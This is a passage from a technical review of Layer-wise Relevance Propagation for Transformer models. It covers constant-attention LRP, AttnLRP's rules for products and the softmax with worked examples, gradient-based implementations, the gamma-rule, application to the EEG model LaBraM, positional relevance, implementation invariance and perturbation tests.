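In the example, the tokens receive 2 × 0.731 = 1.462 and 1 × 0.269 = 0.269, which add up to 1.731. The query receives nothing. Ali and colleagues treat normalization the same way, by holding the standard deviation fixed. Applying both rules requires no special code or extra computation. The user tells the software not to compute gradients through the attention weights and the standard deviation, then runs Gradient×Input as usual.

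This method, which may be called constant-attention LRP, passed its own test of conservation. On a model for movie reviews and another for handwritten digits, the scores added up to the output, apart from small differences that probably came from biases. With Gradient×Input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the output.

The team also tested faithfulness on nine datasets by starting from an empty input and adding the most relevant parts first. Using the attention and normalization rules together scored best on all nine, but most of the gain came from the normalization rule. On one set of movie reviews, the score (the average probability of the correct class as parts were added) was 0.847 for Gradient×Input, 0.855 with only the attention rule, 0.907 with only the normalization rule and 0.908 with both. On two datasets, the attention rule alone did slightly worse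 than Gradient×Input. The experiments therefore strongly support holding the standard deviation constant, but provide much weaker evidence for doing the same with attention.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. They explained the difference between the positive and negative logits, which removes anything that raises both equally. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the classification most strongly towards positive, while "Chan" and "Castro" were among the names that pushed most strongly towards negative.

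Arras and colleagues trace the attention rule to earlier work on recurrent networks, where the same idea assigns all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate that controls it. They also note that the early code for Transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. The scores published in 2022 therefore come from a partial version of the method.

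### What constant attention leaves out

The recent paper *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also holds attention constant, in image Transformers, but for a different reason and without citing Ali and colleagues. DAVE treats each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input. The layer's gradient is then the matrix itself plus a term for how the matrix changes when the input changes slightly. DAVE drops the second term because it makes heatmaps unstable. For an attention layer, this is the same as treating the attention weights as constants. DAVE then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which removes grid patterns caused by cutting the image into patches.

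In tests by Wróbel and colleagues, DAVE, which holds attention constant, located objects more accurately than AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the softmax. The tests do not isolate the effect of constant attention, because only DAVE averaged over altered copies. A heatmap that covers the labelled object is also plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which holds attention constant too, offers a closer comparison. Letting the full gradient through the attention block reduced its localization score from 0.711 to 0.624, although this tested the plain gradient rather than a rule designed for the softmax. Even *AttnLRP* recommends bypassing the softmax in image Transformers when speed matters, because the loss of faithfulness in standard models is minimal.

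Treating attention weights as constants leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did. *Playing the Network Backward* describes its result as explaining the network "conditioned on its realized attention pattern". Queries and keys receive no relevance, so a token can receive relevance from an attention layer only through its value. In the example with values of 10 and 0, constant-attention LRP gives the first token 7.3 and the neighbour 0, although the neighbour's key lowers the output from 10 to 7.3.

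A heatmap could miss a shortcut in an EEG model in the same way. If a patch containing an eye movement determined which other patches the model attended to, but its own value added little, the heatmap would highlight those other patches and leave the eye movement almost blank.

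## The AttnLRP rules for attention, step by step

Constant-attention LRP stops at the attention weights. AttnLRP, short for attention-aware LRP, continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive relevance for redirecting attention even if its own value adds nothing. The 2024 paper *AttnLRP* derives the rules by approximating each operation in the network with a first-order Taylor expansion:

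f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji x_i + b̃_j

J_ji is the rate at which output j changes with input i at a chosen reference point. The bias b̃_j is the part of the output that the inputs' terms do not account for, including the approximation error. If output j has relevance R_j, input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (J_ji x_i / f_j(x)) · R_j

and the bias absorbs the rest. In a linear layer, J_ji is simply the weight, so this is the basic LRP rule, and a small ε in the denominator turns it into the ε-rule. For the other operations, the result depends on the reference point and on whether the bias keeps its share.

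### From the top of a block to the attention layer

Relevance reaches a block from above as one score for each number in each token's vector. The block's last operation is a residual connection, which adds the feed-forward layer's output to its input. LXT, the library that implements AttnLRP, applies the ε-rule to additions. Suppose one number in a token's vector is 4, of which 3 came along the residual connection and 1 from the feed-forward layer. If its relevance is 2, the residual connection receives 1.5 and the feed-forward layer 0.5. The residual connection around the attention layer works the same way. Attention rollout, in contrast, always counts the residual connection and the attention layer equally.

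In the feed-forward layer, the ε-rule applies to both linear layers. The nonlinear function between them computes each output from a single input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. This is the identity rule, R_i = R_j.

AttnLRP also uses the identity rule for the division by the standard deviation in normalization. It uses the ε-rule for the subtraction of the mean and the learned scaling that follows. In the earlier example, normalization turned (3, 1) into (1, −1). With the standard deviation held fixed at 1, the first output is half of 3 minus half of 1. If this output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, whereas Gradient×Input would give both zero.

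In practice, this is the rule that Ali and colleagues had already proposed by holding the standard deviation constant. *AttnLRP* adds a derivation that places the reference point at zero instead of at the actual input. At zero, each output of the division depends only on its own input, so that input receives all the relevance.

AttnLRP places the reference point at the actual input for the softmax but at zero for normalization, because the bias in normalization would otherwise absorb nearly all the relevance. This inconsistency makes the derivation less convincing. As with the image rules, the Taylor expansion gives a reason for each rule but does not show that the rule is the only right one.

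### Dividing a product equally

The attention calculation needs new rules, which are easiest to follow in a head with one query and two tokens. The query is 1, the keys are ln 3 (about 1.099) and 0, and the scaling factor is 1, so the scores are also ln 3 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 2 and −2, the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. We assign this output a relevance of 1.

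The output is the sum of two products, 1.5 and −0.5, and the ε-rule gives them relevance of 1.5 and −0.5. AttnLRP then divides each product's relevance equally between its two factors. The values receive 0.75 and −0.25, and so do the attention weights. With a matrix A of attention weights, a matrix V of values and the output O = AV, the relevance of one weight is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε)

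The 2 in the denominator keeps the total relevance from doubling when the ε-rule treats each factor in turn as fixed. The relevance of a value is the same expression summed over the output tokens j.

*AttnLRP* derives the equal split in two ways. One uses a Taylor expansion of the product ab. The derivative with respect to a is b, so the term for a is ab, and the term for b is also ab. These terms sum to 2ab, which leaves a bias of −ab. Dividing the bias equally between the two factors gives each of them ab/2.

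The other derivation uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the total, and averages over all possible orders. If both factors start at zero, adding the first one changes nothing and adding the second one produces the whole product. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each receives half of the product.

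The Shapley argument depends on starting from zero, which is odd for attention weights because they always sum to 1. Starting from even attention would be just as reasonable. In the example, the first weight would then start at 0.5 instead of 0, and the Shapley calculation would split the first product, 1.5, into 1.25 for the value and 0.25 for the weight. The equal split is therefore a convention with a clear rationale, but not the only possible one. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also proves that AttnLRP's product rules can give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function.

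The same rule applies wherever a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA 2 multiply two vectors, one of which acts as a gate for the other. Mixtral 8x7b, a language model with several feed-forward layers called experts, multiplies each expert's output by a weight from a softmax. Constant-attention LRP would treat the gate and the expert's weight as fixed numbers, while AttnLRP gives each of them half of the relevance of its product.

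### The softmax and its virtual bias

The two attention weights in the example now have relevance of 0.75 and −0.25, which sums to 0.5. To pass it on to the scores, AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual input. With scores x and weights s, the rates of change are

∂s_j/∂x_i = s_j(1 − s_j) if i = j, and −s_j s_i otherwise

Raising a score increases its own weight and lowers all the others. Inserting these rates into the general formula and adding up the shares that score i receives from all the weights gives

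R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j))

The expression in brackets compares the relevance of weight i with the relevance it would have if all the values were equal. If all the values were equal, the choice of token would not matter, so the bracket would be zero and the scores would correctly receive no relevance.

In the example, the first score receives 1.099 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.412. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. The bias absorbs the remaining 0.088 of the 0.5 relevance assigned to the weights.

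The 0.412 consists of two equal shares of 0.206, one from each weight. The second weight passes on a positive share even though its own relevance is −0.25. Its relevance is negative because it multiplies the value −2 and lowers the output. A higher first score reduces the second weight and so raises the output.

The first score is the product of the query and the first key, so the product rule gives each of them 0.206. Here are the results for the whole head, next to those of the two simpler methods:

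| Input | AttnLRP | Constant-attention LRP | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value (2) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second value (−2) | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Query (1) | 0.206 | 0 | 0.824 |
| First key (ln 3) | 0.206 | 0 | 0.824 |
| Second key (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.912 | 1 | 2.648 |

Within a single head, AttnLRP gives the same scores as Gradient×Input, except that it halves those of the values and divides those of the queries and keys by four. In a full model, the ε-rule then carries these scores back through the three matrices that produced the queries, keys and values. A token's relevance at the start of the attention layer is the sum of the relevance it receives as a query, a key and a value. The residual connection then adds its share.

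AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the neighbouring token from the earlier example, whereas constant-attention LRP assigned it none. The token's key receives −0.49, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the actual drop of 2.7.

A key's relevance may not even have the right sign, because the rule compares the token's score with a score of zero rather than with the token's absence. In the worked head, the second token takes a quarter of the attention and lowers the output from 2 to 1, but its key receives no relevance because it is zero. If the neighbour in the earlier example had a negative score, it would still draw attention away from the first token, but its key would receive positive relevance.

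### The dispute over strict conservation

AttnLRP lets the softmax absorb relevance, whereas Ali and colleagues wanted every layer to pass on exactly the relevance it received. According to *AttnLRP*, they hold that a linear decomposition of a nonlinear function should normally have no bias. *AttnLRP* applies this to products and normalization, which return zero when their inputs are zero. But the softmax returns 1/N when all N scores are zero, so the paper attributes this amount to a virtual bias.

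In the worked head, the score terms contribute 0.206 to the first weight and −0.206 to the second. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the biases are 0.544 and 0.456, close to the 0.5 that each weight would equal if the scores were zero. The net absorption is only 0.088 because the two weights have relevance of opposite sign, so most of what their biases absorb cancels.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can do more harm than the loss it prevents. The two early methods in the previous section conserve relevance but can cause numerical explosions. Another option is to leave out the bias and scale up the remaining terms until they account for all the relevance. *AttnLRP* warns that this can reverse signs, as it would in the worked head. The second weight is 0.25, but its only remaining term is −0.206. Dividing by this negative number would turn the weight's supporting share of 0.206 into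 an opposing share of −0.25. The scores would still receive 0.5 in total, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

Ali and colleagues avoid all of these problems by sending no relevance through the softmax. Their result of 1.5 and −0.5 shows exactly how the values produced the output, given the attention weights. AttnLRP also traces relevance back to what produced the weights, but doing so means it no longer conserves relevance exactly.

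The argument from zero scores has a weakness, because zero has no special meaning for a softmax. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the weights, and therefore the output, unchanged. The total relevance of the scores is still 0.412, but the first score now receives 0.787 and the second, which previously received nothing, receives −0.375. The size of the virtual bias is therefore better justified than the way AttnLRP divides the remaining relevance between the scores.

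The bias also absorbs large amounts of relevance in some ordinary cases. If all the scores are zero, they receive no relevance, and the bias takes the entire half that the product rule gave to the weights. The same happens if all the values are equal. It also happens if one token gets practically all the attention, because small changes in the scores then no longer affect the weights. In each case, only half of the head's relevance reaches the block's input, through the values. If a signal passes through such heads in several successive blocks, its relevance halves each time, while relevance on the residual connections does not.

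The translation heads that Voita and colleagues found most relevant generally focused on one token, so AttnLRP may be least informative about the queries and keys of some important heads. *AttnLRP* notes that the values still receive their half of the relevance. A softmax at the model's output has no second route for relevance, which is one reason to start from a logit instead of a probability.

The bias can also add relevance. If the second value in the worked head were −4, the output would be 0.5 and the weights would have a total relevance of 0.25, but the softmax would pass on 0.618. AttnLRP's total can therefore be above or below the logit, so users cannot read the scores as exact percentages of it.

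### Computing relevance with ordinary gradients

The first version of LXT applied these rules by replacing every layer's backward calculation with one that returned relevance instead of a gradient. Arras and colleagues found a simpler method that changes only some of the operations and leaves the rest to PyTorch, software that runs many neural networks. PyTorch records each operation as the network computes its output, then works backward through the record to compute the gradients. Its detach instruction makes it treat a chosen term as a constant during the backward calculation, without changing the term's value.

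Eberle and colleagues had used this technique for constant-attention LRP in 2023. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved that each modified operation gives the intended relevance. For a product z = ab, the modified version is

ẑ = 0.5ab + [0.5ab]_detached

Its value is still ab, so the model's output does not change. Write ∂a for the gradient of the explained logit with respect to a, and define relevance as value times gradient, so that R_z = z · ∂z. The proof then takes three lines:

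∂a = 0.5 · b · ∂z

R_a = a · ∂a = 0.5 · ab · ∂z

R_a = 0.5 · z · ∂z = 0.5 · R_z

By symmetry, b receives the other half. The complete set of modifications is short:

| Operation | AttnLRP rule | Change to the backward calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | ε-rule | None |
| Nonlinear function g(x) | Identity rule | Write g(x) as x times g(x)/x and detach the ratio |
| Normalization | Identity rule for the division | Detach the standard deviation |
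| Product | Equal split | Detach half of the product |
| Softmax | Taylor expansion with bias | None |

The softmax needs no change because its AttnLRP rule is the same as Gradient×Input for that operation. Linear layers need none because the ε-rule with ε = 0 equals Gradient×Input, as it does in image networks. The gradient version also avoids dividing by each neuron's output in linear layers. This division is a source of error in the explicit version, which needs ε to keep the result stable. The size of ε is arbitrary and affects small outputs most.

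Arras and colleagues released their code as a toolbox called LRPx and compared its speed with the explicit LXT's on 1,000 sentences, using two types of graphics processor. LRPx was faster by a median factor of 1.83 to 1.98 for the language model BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 for Llama-3.2-1B. LXT has since adopted the method. Its project page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, recommends the gradient version for most users and keeps the explicit one mainly for understanding the mathematics. According to the page, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, which matters to companies that want to build it into medical products.

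Using the library takes only a few lines of code. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, the user applies the modifications to the model, runs it on an input, computes the gradient of the chosen logit in PyTorch, and multiplies the gradient by the input. The same gradient calculation also gives the relevance in any other layer, once the gradient at that layer is multiplied by the layer's values.

The signs of the scores can be misleading when the chosen logit is negative. GPT-2, an older language model, mostly produces negative logits, and the guide warns that the signs in its heatmaps can then be reversed, especially for short texts. The guide suggests explaining the chosen logit minus the average of all the logits, which removes any constant that the model adds to every logit.

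### Cost in computation and memory

LRP needs one forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and one backward pass. Perturbation methods remove or alter parts of the input and run the model again each time. Even the faster ones need about one forward pass per token. For image models, *AttnLRP* included a sampling method called KernelSHAP, which used 2,000 altered copies of each image, but it left this method out for the larger language models because of the computation required.

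For EEG, removing each of LaBraM's patches in turn would take up to 256 forward passes per recording and would give only one score per one-second patch. Removing each of the 51,200 values in four seconds of 64-electrode EEG would take 51,200 passes, while LRP scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues report that training and evaluating five versions of a model and computing their LRP scores typically took less than five hours on one graphics processor.

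LRP needs more memory than perturbation methods. A perturbation method can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, but LRP needs them again for its backward pass. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing the results of only some layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which requires a second forward pass. Memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to both *AttnLRP*'s complexity table and LXT's project page, although the paper's text describes the growth as logarithmic.

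Very large models can still require too much memory. *AttnLRP* reports that its method could not explain the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 at its full input length of 4,096 tokens on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, whereas a perturbation method could. LXT now also supports models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which take up less memory. LaBraM-Base has 5.8 million parameters, making it thousands of times smaller than that version of LLaMA 2.

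### Why image models need the γ-rule

The ε-rule works well for the linear layers of language models, producing heatmaps with little visible noise. In image Transformers, it produces noisy heatmaps because of shattered gradients. *AttnLRP* suggests that text may be less affected because it consists of discrete words, but does not test this explanation.

The remedy is the γ-rule, in a more general form than the one for ReLU networks. Because a Transformer's internal values are often negative, this form strengthens positive contributions z_ij instead of positive weights. For a neuron with a positive output z_j, it is

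R_i←j = (z_ij + γz_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a neuron with a negative output, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. With γ = 0.25, contributions of −2 and 1 therefore receive the same 1.67 and −0.67 as contributions of 2 and −1 did in the earlier example. In both cases, the rule favours the contributions that agree with the neuron's output.

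After testing many combinations, *AttnLRP* chose a γ of 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and kept the ε-rule for linear layers inside attention. On the image Transformer ViT-B-16, this raised the faithfulness score from 2.79 to 6.19. Holding attention constant with the same γ-rules gave 6.06. For this model, the choice of rule for the linear layers therefore mattered far more than whether relevance passed through the softmax.

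The γ-rule also has a softmax version, which counts only positive terms, including a positive bias. In the worked head, it would give the first score 0.206 instead of 0.412, because it leaves out the benefit of reducing the harmful second weight. In the paper's results, this version improved faithfulness in image models, but it takes more computation.

How a user chooses γ for a new model matters. *AttnLRP* compares settings with a faithfulness test. LXT's guide generates heatmaps for 15 combinations of γ values and suggests judging them by eye. This is faster, but it selects for heatmaps that look plausible rather than ones that are faithful to the model.

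### The combined rules for LaBraM

LaBraM has a convolutional front end like an image network and a stack of Transformer blocks like a language model, so Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used different LRP rules for each part. They used LXT's gradient version of AttnLRP to propagate relevance from the logit back through the prediction layer and the 12 attention blocks. For the convolutions that encode each patch, they used Zennit, a library with a wider choice of LRP rules. They applied the w²-rule to the input layer and the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 to the convolutions above it, both with ε = 10⁻⁶.

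Between the convolutions and the attention blocks, LaBraM adds learned vectors for time and electrode to each encoded patch. As relevance passes back through this addition, the ε-rule assigns a share to these vectors, and that share never reaches the voltages. The next section examines this loss.

The rules for the convolutions affect time courses much more than maps of the head. Each convolution stays within a patch, so its rule mostly moves relevance around within one second of one electrode's signal. A map of the head adds up the scores over time, so it should depend little on these rules. Because the w²-rule ignores the voltages within each 75-millisecond window, detail finer than that in a time course may reflect the filters more than the signal.

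The choice of rules for the attention blocks is more open to question. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used the equivalent of the ε-rule in all the linear layers in these blocks, as *AttnLRP* does for text. However, LaBraM's input is a continuous signal cut into patches, which resembles an image more than a sequence of words. If language models avoid noisy heatmaps because text is discrete, LaBraM may need the γ-rule in its feed-forward layers as well. Their faithfulness test compared this configuration with Gradient×Input and a random order of electrodes, but not with other values of γ.

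## Where the rules fail: position, near-zero activations and rewritten models

### Relevance that belongs to position

LaBraM adds learned vectors for time and electrode to each encoded patch. Suppose one number in the result is 4, of which 2.5 came from the patch, 1 from the electrode vector and 0.5 from the time vector. If this number has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule assigns 1.25 to the patch and 0.75 to the two vectors. The 0.75 does not appear in the heatmap, because the vectors are parameters of the model and not part of the recording.

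In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in DeiT, an image Transformer that adds a learned position vector to each image patch. Position accounted for 16.75% of the total relevance in the smallest version, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest. The share could be quite different in LaBraM.

Their remedy is to redefine the input as a list of pairs, each made up of a token and its position, so that both can receive relevance. For a learned encoding, the network adds a position vector P_i to the token's vector E_i to get z_i, and the position receives

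R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R(z_i)

This is the ε-rule for additions, so the tokens' own scores do not change. The rule keeps the share of relevance that other heatmaps leave out. It also applies to the fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original Transformer.

Many recent language models, including LLaMA, use a rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the input. Instead, every attention layer rotates each token's query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their dot products depend on the distance between tokens. AttnLRP treats the rotation as fixed and passes all the relevance back to the query and key. No relevance disappears, but Bakish and colleagues argue that part of it belongs to position. They treat the rotation as one factor of a product and apply AttnLRP's equal split. With q̃_i and k̃_i as the rotated query and key of token i, its position receives

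R(rotation_i) = ½ R(q̃_i) + ½ R(k̃_i)

If the rotated query and key have relevance of 0.4 and 0.2, position receives 0.3, and the original query and key keep 0.2 and 0.1. Each layer stores its positional relevance separately, so a model with 12 attention layers has 12 positional scores per token.

The rotary rule's positional scores are better understood as showing how much relevance reached each token's queries and keys than how much position mattered. When a token attends to itself, its query and key rotate by the same angle, so their dot product stays the same, yet the rule still assigns half of their relevance to position.

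Bakish and colleagues score each token by adding up only the positive relevance of its vector and of its position in every layer. This discards evidence against the explained output, and the scores no longer sum to the logit, even though loss of conservation was one of their main objections to earlier methods.

In their perturbation tests, the method usually did better than AttnLRP, but not always:

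| Model and test | Better score | AttnLRP | Position-aware LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, movie reviews | Higher | 0.779 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | Higher | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word | Higher | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| DeiT-Base, least relevant patches removed first | Higher | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| DeiT-Tiny, most relevant patches removed first | Lower | 2.8 | 3.6 |

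The largest gain reported in the paper's text is a 51% reduction in an error measure for a small LLaMA model. In the paper's table, that figure is for a variant that uses only the positional scores. The full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92.

Position may not explain these gains. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, their method's score on the movie reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The comparisons do not show how AttnLRP would perform if it also collected positive relevance from every layer.

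They also give a theoretical example in which a model's output depends only on position and LRP gives every token a score of zero. They call this unfaithful, but zero is the right score for the tokens because changing them would not change the output. The heatmap lacks a separate score for position.

A separate score would also suit EEG. An electrode's learned vector is the same in every recording, so it cannot by itself distinguish a left-fist trial from a right-fist one. Adding the vector's relevance to the map of the head could highlight an electrode whose voltages the model hardly used.

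### Tiny activations and discrete codes

NeuroRVQ was the most accurate of the six EEG foundation models that Širca and colleagues tested, but they could not explain its predictions with AttnLRP. Its convolutional encoder produces vectors with values of around 0.01. They report that the ε-rule divides by near-zero activations, which multiplied the relevance by about 100 in each block. Over 12 blocks, this compounds to a factor of about 10²⁴, and the resulting maps had no recognisable spatial structure.

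Relevance grows by a factor of 100 or more only if positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as they can in any network. Small values alone do not cause this growth. Contributions of 0.02 and −0.01 add up to 0.01, and a relevance of 1 divides into 2 and −1, just as it would for contributions of 2 and −1. A larger ε would limit the growth, but when contributions are this small, it would also absorb much of the relevance. With ε = 0.01, the contributions of 0.02 and −0.01 would receive 1 and −0.5, and ε would absorb half of the total.

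The failure may also depend on the implementation. Širca and colleagues describe the explicit version of the ε-rule, which divides by the outputs of linear layers. LXT's gradient version avoids this division, so it would be worth trying on NeuroRVQ before concluding that AttnLRP cannot explain the model.

BrainOmni presents a different obstacle because its Transformer receives entries from a fixed dictionary as input, whereas LaBraM uses such a dictionary only as a target during pretraining. A frozen network, the tokeniser, compresses the recording and replaces each compressed vector with a dictionary entry. A small change in the recording usually leaves the chosen entry the same, and occasionally switches it. The output's slope with respect to the recording is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a Taylor expansion at the actual input would assign all the relevance to the bias.

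For both models, Širca and colleagues used Gradient×Input instead, which produced clearer maps. An exact gradient would also stop at BrainOmni's dictionary, so they presumably used a substitute that they don't specify, such as treating the replacement step as if it returned its input unchanged. Another option would be to remove the step. The heatmap would then explain a slightly different model, but one that is at least as accurate. When they skipped the step in a separate test, BrainOmni's average balanced accuracy over ten datasets rose from 66.4% to 68.1%.

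To check the fallback, they computed Gradient×Input for four models on which AttnLRP was stable, including LaBraM, and found similar spatial patterns. This is limited support because the maps averaged the size of the relevance over time and many trials, using only correct predictions in the most confident quarter. Such averaging can hide the noise that makes Gradient×Input unreliable for a single recording. The check also could not include the two models for which they needed the fallback. Any difference between BrainOmni's map and LaBraM's may come from the model or the attribution method.

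### Different heatmaps for the same function

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks the same attributions. Gradients have this property because they depend only on how the output changes with the input. Many LRP rules lack it because they divide relevance at each intermediate step, and two equivalent networks can have different steps.

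AttnLRP's equal split provides a simple example. Suppose a network multiplies x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, and its output of 24 is the relevance to divide:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ as one product | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If the rule treats x₁x₂x₃ as one product, each factor receives a third of the relevance. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the rule gives half of the relevance to their product and half to x₃, then splits the first half equally between x₁ and x₂. The shares of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

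*AttnLRP* justifies the equal split between two factors with the Shapley value. For three factors, the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each, because each comes last in a third of the possible orders. Applying the two-factor rule twice gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead, which contradicts that justification.

You et al. found the same problem in attention layers without a softmax. Such a layer can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), which give the same result. They trained a small network of this kind to recognise handwritten digits, then used AttnLRP to explain both versions with the same weights. The two sets of relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

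You and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy implementation invariance. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of zero, it gives each factor in the example a score of 8, however the factors are grouped. In their test, its scores for the two versions were identical but had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so implementation invariance does not make an explanation faithful. AttnLRP's correlations with that effect were close to zero.

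The criticism applies only to some LRP rules. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input, so it gives the same result when the model is rewritten as an equivalent network. Rules that reduce noise, such as the γ-rule, lack this property. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that LRP could outperform every other method they tested on image networks, but only with carefully chosen rules, and that its performance depended on how the model was formulated.

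One defence of LRP is that it explains how a network computes its outputs, and not only which output it gives for each input. *Playing the Network Backward* states that "the object of interest is the backward calculation itself" and treats the heatmap as a projection of that calculation. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) also allows for attribution methods that depend on how a network is implemented, although its own framework excludes them.

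The defence works well for questions about a network's internal parts. If two networks give the same answers through different attention heads, explanations of which heads mattered should differ too. The defence works less well for heatmaps of the input. A researcher who asks which electrodes a model used wants to know how its output depends on their voltages, and the order of two multiplications does not affect that.

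A network's computation does not determine a single heatmap, because its architecture is compatible with more than one set of backward rules, as *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges. LRP users also rewrite networks before explaining them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes canonization, which replaces a model with an equivalent one that lacks components LRP handles badly. For example, it can merge batch normalization, which rescales values using stored statistics, into the preceding layer. If LRP were meant to explain the original computation, canonization would change what it explains.

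For a standard Transformer, the practical risk is smaller than the three-factor example suggests. The two products can't be regrouped because there is a softmax between them, and all copies of LaBraM perform them in the same order. The problem matters more when researchers compare heatmaps from different architectures. You and colleagues suggest applying one rule to a larger part of the attention layer, so that the order of operations inside that part no longer matters, but they leave the rule to future work.

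### Covering new architectures

New architectures also need new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that LXT supports a short list of model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and image Transformers, and needs a modified version of each. Širca and colleagues had to write their own backward calculations for EEG-model operations that LXT did not cover.

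Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP assigns rules to basic operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. It works backward from the output through PyTorch's computation graph, which records these operations, and applies one of 47 rules at each. A new architecture therefore needs no new code if it uses only operations that these rules cover.

PyTorch stores only the values it needs for gradients. In the addition 3 + 1 = 4, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 whatever the inputs are, so PyTorch does not store the 3 and the 1, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds operations whose outputs it can retrieve. It recomputes the steps from there to the addition to recover the 3 and the 1, then divides the relevance and passes the shares back along the paths it has already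 searched. In residual connections, two paths can each be waiting for the other, so DynamicLRP lets a search run ahead when this happens.

For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute value of each input. If the inputs are 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, the ε-rule gives 3 and −1, while their rule gives 1.5 and 0.5. Neither share can exceed the total, which prevents relevance from growing explosively when inputs cancel. However, the input that lowered the sum now receives positive relevance.

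DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 (99.92%) of the 31,465 operations in 15 image, text and audio models. The other 25 were of two types that Lee and Millan Arias say would be easy to add. The percentage measures how many operations have a rule, not whether the rules are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested the explanations on four models.

On the image Transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a perturbation test in which higher is better. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96. On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69, but DynamicLRP was slower and again used more memory. The ViT-B-16 result does not test the rule for the softmax, because Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance only through the values, as in constant-attention LRP.

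They also computed relevance for two language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. The word with the highest relevance was part of the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model may also rely on words outside the answer to find it.

Choosing rules by operation can make heatmaps depend more on how a programmer wrote the code. If the programmer writes a normalization layer as squares, an average and a multiplication, the multiplication gets the general rule for products instead of the special rule for normalization. None of the 15 models was an EEG model. DynamicLRP could save researchers from writing new code for each EEG model, but BrainOmni's dictionary step would still have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

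## Testing a heatmap by removing parts of the input

Researchers use a perturbation test to compare heatmaps from different LRP rules, because neither conservation nor a Taylor expansion determines which rules are right. They remove the parts of the input that a heatmap ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

Bach and colleagues first did this in 2015 by flipping pixels in black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by relevance, and replaced them one after another with random values. Their score is the average drop in the output over L replacements:

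AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0…L} ⟨f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", where the curve plots the output against the number of replacements.

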